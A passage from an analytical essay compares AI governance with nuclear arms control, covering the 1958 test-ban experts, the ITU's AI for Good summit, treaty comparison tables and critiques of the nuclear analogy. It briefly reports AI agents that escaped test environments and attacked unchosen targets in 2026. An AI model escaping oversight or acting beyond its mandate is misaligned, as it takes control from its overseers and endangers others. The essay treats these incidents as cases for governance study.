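The experts had seismic records from only one underground nuclear explosion, of 1.7 kilotons. Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The Americans calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites of between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year, and the experts could not agree on who would authorise the visits.

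In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* the next day, Eisenhower (1958) offered to begin negotiating a test ban by 31 October. He also offered to stop American tests for a year from that date unless the Soviet Union resumed its own.

The agreement among the experts did not last. New American explosions that October produced more data, and by late 1959 the two sides could not agree on how to read them. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the two formulas they used to convert an explosion's yield in kilotons (*Y*) into a seismic magnitude (*M*):

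American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The American and Soviet formulas give almost identical results for a test of 45 kilotons, but for one kiloton the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the American figure meant picking out a test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year, and the Soviet figure from only 3,000. American physicists also argued that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea.

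Nobody built the network, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. But the dispute led the US Defense Department to increase government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could meet the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

### Which meeting AI for Good resembles

| | 1955 conference | 1958 conference of experts | AI for Good, 2026 |
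|---|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | What can atomic energy do for people? | How can outsiders detect a nuclear test? | What can AI do for people? |
| **Participants** | 1,428 | Small teams from eight countries | Over 12,000, including the WSIS Forum |
| **What they produced** | Research papers, some of them newly declassified | A design for a monitoring network | Standards work, courses, contests and demonstrations |
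| **Link to control** | Safeguards talks soon afterwards | Test-ban talks ten weeks later | A Global Dialogue the same week, which agreed no limits |

AI for Good is much closer to the 1955 conference. It is large and open, and most of its programme concerns applications. Digital Watch's *ITU puts AI and creativity in focus at Geneva summit* describes a 2026 programme that included the singer John Legend on AI and music, robotic musical performances, an art contest and a film festival with more than 1,200 entries. The 1955 conference also had a large exhibition, but scientists there disclosed work that their governments had kept secret. The ITU has reported no comparable disclosure by an AI company at its summits.

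The comparison with Atoms for Peace fails because the IAEA could offer uranium and reactors in exchange for inspection, whereas AI for Good offers courses, contests and technical advice and requires no inspection in return.

AI for Good's offer is also safer than that of Atoms for Peace. Fischer quotes the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission on promoting and controlling atomic energy: "the success of the one tended to hurt the cause of the other." In 1956 American officials considered abandoning Atoms for Peace, but decided that other suppliers would take over. AI for Good hardly faces this dilemma, because a health questionnaire in Kiswahili does not bring a country closer to AGI. For the same reason, the ITU has little to offer that would persuade a government to accept inspection in return.

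The closest AI counterpart to the 1958 meeting may be the dialogue the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, although neither government has said it will study how to verify a limit.

### What the ITU could contribute

The best argument for building on AI for Good is that the ITU, which runs it, includes both leading AI powers. On 16 November 2026, ITU members elected the United States and China to its governing Council for 2027–2030, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The Trump administration voted against the Scientific Panel but wanted a seat at the ITU, probably because the agency coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits that American companies need. Both governments could discuss AGI there without joining a new body, though membership doesn't mean that either would.

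The ITU also knows how to write standards that rivals can use. By July 2025 it had published more than 150 AI standards and was working on over 100 more, according to Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation*. In November 2026, 179 member states agreed on its priorities for the next four years at a conference in Doha. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists secure and interoperable AI, international AI standards and training for developing countries among those priorities. Its list contains no limits or inspections, but a standard can help with verification without setting a limit. For example, the ITU's engineers could specify what a government's warning about an escaped AI agent should contain.

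Developing countries have a larger part in AI for Good than in most talks about advanced AI. Digital Watch reports that 85% of ITU members had no AI policy in 2025 and that only 32 countries had significant computing power. A government without any AI officials would struggle to register a data centre or check who was renting its chips, so training them could help a later agreement work. African policymakers also form the largest regional group of policymakers on the AI for Good Commission, as Munga (2026) notes in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*

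However, wider participation does not necessarily lead to stricter controls. When India and Brazil joined the negotiations on the IAEA's Statute in 1956, India devised the formula for allocating seats on the agency's Board. It also tried to weaken safeguards, with some Soviet support. Countries that join an organisation to get a technology have little reason to welcome inspectors who might restrict it.

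The ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, coordinated the first Global Dialogue, and the ITU opened its AI for Good summit immediately afterwards. The 1955 safeguards talks suggest that a few technical experts from the leading AI countries could use such a week to meet quietly, while many of their colleagues are in Geneva. But the next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, so the two events will no longer be held together.

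### Whose interests the summit serves

The ITU has no mandate to inspect or restrict AI for security reasons. The 1958 experts also had no power to enforce anything, but their governments had chosen them to answer a question and were waiting for the answer. Most people at AI for Good represent only themselves or their employers, so a technical agreement among them would not commit anyone to act on it.

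Critics have focused on the role of companies. In July 2026 more than 30 civil society groups signed ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), which objected to the "apparent absence" of meaningful civil society and academic representation on the new Commission. The groups welcomed AI for Good and praised the Global Dialogue's efforts to include them. They asked for a real role in setting the Commission's priorities and an explanation of how its work would relate to the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.

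Munga also sees closely overlapping agendas and asks what the Commission can deliver that other bodies can't. The Commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which issued more than 70 policy recommendations over 15 years and helped start a project to connect schools to the internet, but missed several of its more ambitious targets. Only 36% of people in Africa use the internet. Persuasion was therefore not enough even for a goal that almost everyone supported, and limits on AI would have powerful opponents.

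The most serious complaint comes from Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Her keynote at the 2025 summit was about the idea that AI can solve social problems. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she submitted an abstract more than a month before the speech and her slides a week before. Two hours before she was due to speak, organisers told her to change the slides substantially or hold an informal conversation on stage without any.

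Birhane removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also cut a slide about Meta and illegal downloading of data, as Goudarzi (2025) reports in *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But she refused to drop a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers told her to withdraw but relented about ten minutes later, and she gave the speech.

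The ITU replied that speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. It did not deny demanding cuts, according to Coda Story. Birhane told Coda Story that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised.

Most of what is known about the negotiation comes from Birhane. The war in Gaza divides the UN's members, so the organisers may have feared offending governments as much as companies. That explains their objection to the logos less convincingly, since she says they offered to accept the slide if she added hundreds of other logos. The episode matters for AI control because a public register of serious incidents would have to name the companies responsible. Executives from Microsoft and Amazon now sit on the Commission, and Microsoft sponsored the 2026 summit. The IAEA, by contrast, names the countries it reports on, including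 members of its own Board.

Birhane counted 37 industry speakers among the 82 on the summit's main stage, compared with five academics and three people from civil society. The week before, scholars and human rights advocates had signed *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, which called on the UN to stop legitimising an industry that they said was enabling abuses. Birhane told Goudarzi that large general-purpose AI "has to go" and that small models built for particular purposes should replace it, but neither she nor the signatories are asking for an "IAEA for AI". Even a supporter of the summit could agree with her that the ITU should judge its success by improvements in people's lives instead of counting visitors and apps.

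### What the ITU has claimed

AI for Good's defenders can fairly say it never promised to control AGI. Its founders wanted to apply AI to problems such as hunger and disease. The ITU still describes the summit as a place for talks and demonstrations of how AI can speed up sustainable development. In July 2026 the ITU said the summit would build on the Global Dialogue by "connecting principles with practice" (ITU, 2026), which leaves negotiating the principles to the Dialogue.

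But the ITU has sometimes claimed a larger role. In an ITU press release (2024), Doreen Bogdan-Martin said that the summit "sets the path for inclusive AI governance". Governance can mean many things short of a limit on AGI, but if the ITU claims to set its path, people can reasonably ask what kind of governance it is working towards.

Bogdan-Martin's 2026 speech is the closest an ITU leader has come to addressing the control of advanced AI. She said that human agency was the power "to stay in control", and that technology has agency only if people decide to give it. Later that month OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked targets nobody had chosen for them. People had given those agents some freedom to act without deciding how they would use it. The practical measure in her speech was the planned identity standards for AI agents, which would not stop an agent from escaping.

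The defence therefore answers the charge that AI for Good has failed at its own task, but anyone who uses it also concedes that control is the job of others. A government that cites the summit as evidence of progress towards controlling AGI is claiming more than the ITU does.

### Signs of a step towards control

The nuclear cases suggest five developments that outsiders could look for.

| Sign | Nuclear precedent | Position in late 2026 |
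|---|---|---|
| **A standard for declaring compute** | Accounting for nuclear material | The ITU has discussed thresholds but has announced no standard |
| **An agreed definition of a serious incident** | The 1971 list of events to report | The EU has a legal definition; the United States and China have not agreed on one |
| **A government-backed study of detection** | The 1958 conference of experts | None announced at AI for Good |
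| **Benefits in exchange for inspection** | IAEA help with reactors and fuel | None |
| **A way to identify AI agents** | Serial numbers on missiles under New START | The ITU started a focus group in July 2026 |

The seismologists' two formulas show why a compute standard would matter. Suppose an inspector knows that 10,000 H100 chips ran for 30 days. If they ran at 40% utilisation and 990 trillion operations a second, they performed about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they ran at 50% utilisation and used less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed, they performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵. With a limit of 2 × 10²⁵, the developer could be under it on the first estimate and over it on the second. Engineers would find it easier to agree on a method now than after one government had accused another of cheating, when each side's experts would have a national position to defend.

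A definition of a serious incident would be useful sooner, because the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting one. The EU's AI Act defines such incidents mainly by harm, including deaths and serious disruption to critical infrastructure. An agent that escaped but did no damage might not count, although another government would probably want to know about it. The ITU's focus group on agent identity could draft a reporting format that covered escapes as well as harm, but the United States and China would still have to decide to use it.

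Eisenhower had told the 1958 experts what their work was for, and he offered to stop testing the day after they finished. No ITU standard can provide that kind of political backing, and neither the United States nor China has said what it would do if experts found a reliable way to verify compliance with a limit on AI training.

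## What the cases share and where the nuclear comparison fails

The table answers the five questions about arms control for the nuclear cases and their AI counterparts.

| Case | What is controlled | Limit | Checks | After a breach | Who takes part or can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan (1946, never adopted)** | Uranium, thorium and dangerous plants | No dangerous work outside the Authority | International ownership and inspection | Fixed penalties | All states, with no veto over punishment |
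| **NPT and IAEA safeguards (1970)** | Nuclear material in states without the bomb | No diversion to weapons | Accounts, seals, cameras and inspectors | Report to the Security Council | Nearly all states; five can veto penalties |
| **North Korea deal (1994)** | Plutonium production | Complete freeze | IAEA inspectors | Fuel oil could stop | United States and North Korea |
| **Iran deal (2015)** | Uranium and centrifuges | 3.67% enrichment, 300 kg | Inspectors with wide access | UN sanctions return | Iran and six powers |
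| **Hotline (1963)** | Nothing | None | None | None | United States and Soviet Union |
| **Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)** | Nuclear tests | Underground only | Fallout and remote sensors | Others may leave | Most states; France and China refused |
| **SALT I (1972)** | Launchers and missile defences | Existing launchers | Satellites | The other side may leave | United States and Soviet Union |
| **INF Treaty and New START** | Missiles and warheads | No intermediate-range missiles; 1,550 warheads | Data exchange and inspectors | The other side may leave | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia |
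| **MAGIC (proposal)** | Large training runs | An amount of compute | Chip monitoring | Members cut off chips | Member states |
| **OpenAI's "IAEA for AI" (proposal)** | The largest AI projects | A threshold still to be set | Inspections and audits | Not specified | Not specified |
| **MIRI draft (proposal)** | Training, chips and research | 10²⁴ FLOP; 16 chips outside monitored sites | Resident monitors and challenge inspections | Sanctions, sabotage or attack | United States and China, each with a veto |
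| **Conditional treaty (proposal)** | Training above a threshold | Unacceptable risk | Audits | Development stops | Member states |
| **Mutual assured AI malfunction** | A bid for superintelligence | No agreed line | Spying | Sabotage | Any state capable of sabotage |
| **White House accord (2026)** | Companies' internal controls | None | Outside auditors | None | Six American companies |
| **US–China channel (2026)** | Nothing | None | None | None | United States and China |
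| **UN Dialogue and AI for Good** | Nothing | None | None | None | Nearly all UN members |

Only two of the nuclear limits are still in force, the NPT and the 1963 test ban. Both let the superpowers continue most of what they were doing. The treaties that cut the superpowers' own arsenals achieved more while they lasted, but all of them have ended. A limit on AGI would fall mainly on the United States and China, so it would have more in common with the treaties that ended.

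Agreement between the strongest powers generally came before effective inspection. The IAEA is older than the NPT, but it could inspect little until the United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to. The Baruch Plan was meant to create the institution and the agreement together, but it produced neither.

Inspectors needed something they could count, a declaration to compare it with and permission to enter the sites. When inspectors could not have all three, negotiators usually changed what the treaty limited. They left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty and counted launchers instead of warheads in 1972. AI researchers chose compute as the thing to limit for the same reason, but AI systems can become more capable under a compute limit, just as the number of warheads could grow under the launcher limit.

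Penalties were the weakest part of most agreements. In the treaties between the superpowers, each side's main recourse was to leave, which deters cheating only while both sides want the treaty. Agreements with many members have also tended to impose light obligations. The NPT has nearly universal membership and requires inspections, but it exempts the five recognised nuclear powers.

### What researchers use the comparison for

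Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint archive and the wider web for English-language articles and policy papers, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. They also had to make recommendations and engage sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory. The last requirement probably removed some of the comparison's critics, so the review is a better guide to how researchers use the comparison than to how many of them accept it.

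Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, especially the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had got past even the security at Los Alamos. He concluded that developers should not put off safety research until they are close to powerful AI, because rivals close behind would leave them little time for it.

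The second area is international rivalry, where researchers mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI is not a specific weapon. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, in which the first to finish gains most. In their model, investment in safety could raise the overall risk because it encouraged competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Boudreaux and colleagues compared the Baruch Plan with the NPT and argued that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI before sharing some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

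The third area is international institutions. Researchers discuss the IAEA more than any other model, and most also stress its limitations. One study of the INF Treaty recommends designing AI systems so that inspectors can tell permitted ones from forbidden ones. The fourth area, domestic safety regulation, is newer, and its researchers are more optimistic. They borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, where the law often makes the operator liable for an accident, caps the liability and requires insurance. One researcher also suggests that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report.

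Hatz's main finding is that researchers use the nuclear comparison for more than copying institutions. They also borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, learn from policies that failed, and cite the plans of 1946 to show that serious people once considered radical forms of control. These uses don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. She also notes that researchers' preferred precedents have shifted from the 1940s to the IAEA and later treaties, and suggests that the most relevant precedent may change faster than researchers can study it.

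A borrowed concept can be useful even in a newspaper column. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, argues that the AI race resembles a game of chicken more than a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the worst result for both is that neither swerves. Gan's payoffs show when this would be true of AI. With a 40% chance of catastrophe, a joint race is worth 1.0 to each country, which is better than the 0.6 it gets by pausing alone. At a 54% chance, the joint race is worth less:

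0.46 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 0.58

Each country would then rather pause alone than race a rival that refused to stop. Each would also gain by convincing its rival that it would never slow down. If governments see the race this way, their public vows to keep racing may be partly bluff.

### The case against a nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the need for the best chips. If freely available models just behind the frontier are good enough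 for most military and criminal purposes, controlling frontier models won't prevent those uses.

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Their third objection is that AI's strategic value grows gradually. Even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, but a slightly better model usually brings a slight advantage. Dumbacher (2025) similarly expects, in *The Path of Most Resistance*, that AGI will follow the path of earlier innovations that do not work by physical destruction. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, but call it ambiguous and unproven. The concession matters because many proposals to control AGI assume such a jump is possible.

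In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept more of the comparison. They agree that both technologies need physical inputs that few countries can supply. But they see no line between peaceful and harmful AI and stress that companies dominate the field. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

They would therefore limit how states behave and worry less about what states possess. Their examples include the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres whatever weapons the ships carry. They suggest adapting its system of advance notice to large training runs. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise developers more closely.

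*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), the earliest of these critiques, said that inspectors can find tiny traces of nuclear material but would struggle to contain software. It also said that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Researchers have since been able to study a real loss of control, the runaway agents of 2026, though the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

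Afina and Lewis suggest approving AI products in stages, as the United States does with medicines. They also propose an international agency inspired by the IPCC, either new or an extension of the ITU. Horowitz and Kahn also name the ITU as a model, so two prominent critiques of the nuclear approach recommend the agency that runs AI for Good. Afina and Lewis admire how the ITU combines standards with regulations that governments revise regularly, although those regulations cover radio and not AI.

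Some critics reject limits under any model. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could make a state much more powerful. Supporters of arms control often share this premise but reach the opposite conclusion.

Hatz replies to critics that the differences between AI and nuclear technology can be instructive. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, that is worth knowing before governments try it. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker defence of building an "IAEA for AI", because that proposal depends on chips resembling uranium in some respects. Baker answers the critics more directly in a 2023 study of verification, arguing that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than problems inspectors have already solved, if inspectors concentrate on chips and researchers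 develop the methods in time.

### How well nuclear control worked

The critics disagree about the nuclear record. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA "extraordinarily successful" at safeguards, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit it with helping to prevent proliferation in Iran "thus far". Inspectors have since lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, which weakens the claim about Iran.

A September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian, argues that admirers of the nuclear system give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. Nobody stopped India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea, which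 were determined to have the bomb.

This account probably gives the institutions too little credit. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries could have the bomb within a decade, yet only nine have it today. Treaties can also reinforce pressure. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to give up its nuclear weapons programme.

The Foreign Affairs article overstates what military force achieved when it says that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq expanded its secret work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

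According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the barriers to building the bomb were largely political, not technological as early pessimists assumed. The trade in civil nuclear technology lowered the technological barriers, but most of the countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. The lack of an AI equivalent to uranium may therefore matter less than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Governments would still need a reason to hold back that outweighs AI's economic benefits, which are much larger than those of enriching uranium.

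The Foreign Affairs article also argues that luck helped prevent a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo. American fighters armed with nuclear weapons also took off to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. A simple calculation shows how little the long peace proves. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be:

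0.99⁸¹ ≈ 44%

Even if the risk of nuclear war had been 2% a year, the chance of having avoided one so far would be about 19%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that arms control kept the risk low, and supporters of an AI treaty should not rely heavily on it.

### Which differences matter

After August 1945, nobody could doubt that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. The Foreign Affairs article argues that AI has had no such moment, and that models escaping from test environments are too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure. This makes control harder to begin. But a terrible demonstration can also make governments want the weapon, as Hiroshima did with Stalin. An accident in which an AI system escaped its owner might be a better deterrent, because it would show the danger without any advantage.

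The harm from AI may also build up gradually. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares it with nuclear winter, the chain of disruption that could follow a nuclear war. Nobody has seen a nuclear winter either. Scientists predicted it from climate models in 1983, so governments have some experience of weighing a danger that has been predicted but never observed.

AI's general usefulness also makes control harder, since a strict limit would affect hospitals and software companies as well as armies. Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast when they say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since France reprocesses used fuel for its power stations. Nuclear regulators still set limits, such as 20% uranium enrichment, though these were somewhat arbitrary. Governments could do the same for AI, but the limits would restrict much more legitimate business.

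Private ownership complicates an international agreement, because a government must be able to control its companies before it can make promises about them. Within a country, though, private ownership can make control easier, because companies need customers and insurance, courts can demand their records, and their employees can resign and speak publicly. Soviet bomb laboratories faced none of these pressures. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks.

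State ownership would not necessarily spread power more widely. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies, who can decide to release models that others may misuse on a large scale, with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She also notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Such a programme would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but military secrecy would also make AI harder to inspect.

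The danger to the builder could make international control easier. The United States had little to fear from its own bombs until the Soviet Union could retaliate, and mutual vulnerability took years to develop. But if superintelligence might escape human control, the first country to build it would be in danger even without a rival. A leader who believed this would have a reason to pause even without perfect verification, as in the trust dilemma. So far, neither the American nor the Chinese government has acted as if it believes this.

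Whether AI has too many actors to control depends on what an agreement is meant to stop. The Scientific Panel estimates that 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States and China, so a limit on the biggest training runs would involve few parties. Stopping the spread of models is much harder because people can copy, transfer and adapt them, as Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* notes in its account of the Foreign Affairs article. Horowitz and Kahn's arguments about diffusion are therefore stronger against an AI version of the NPT than against a temporary limit on the biggest training runs.

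The speed of AI progress makes international control harder. Building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the Second World War, according to Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell by two-thirds every year, it would fall by a factor of more than 500,000 in 12 years. Sixteen H100 chips could then take about eight hours to train a model that would have required 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of that period. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even four years of it would cut the compute needed by a factor of 81.

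Nuclear weapons also developed quickly at first. The first full-scale American hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, was nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Limits on the weapons themselves came 20 years later, when bigger bombs no longer gave either side much advantage. Negotiators on AI would have to agree on limits while each new model still gave its owner a large benefit.

### Other models and an earlier start

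Chemical weapons control may be a closer match for AI, because inspectors routinely visit private factories that make ordinary products, and every member of the treaty must pass laws that bind its companies. Members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, but the treaty has done much less about states that cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention is more of a warning, since it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Klyman and Piliero still see useful ideas in that field, such as grading laboratories by risk and having separate agencies authorise them and shut them down. Civil aviation gives countries a stronger incentive to comply, because they can refuse flights from countries whose regulators don't meet the safety standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. A government could similarly bar AI services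 from countries with weak oversight. It would not need the Security Council's permission, but the ban would do nothing about a dangerous model that its developer kept for internal use.

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, an article in Arms Control Today, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) want work on arms control for AI to start before governments have settled on a model for it. They argue that leading AI companies can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. A company's decision about whether and how to release an AI model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. They therefore want governments, companies, security experts and researchers concerned with human survival to shape the technology together, before early choices become hard to reverse.

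The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an encouraging precedent because it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. Agreement was easier because no government had to give up a working system. It is too late to do the same for large training runs, which already support some of the world's most valuable companies. Such a ban may still suit AI that improves itself without human supervision. But companies already use AI to write much of their code, and every further step towards automated research would give them more to lose from a ban.
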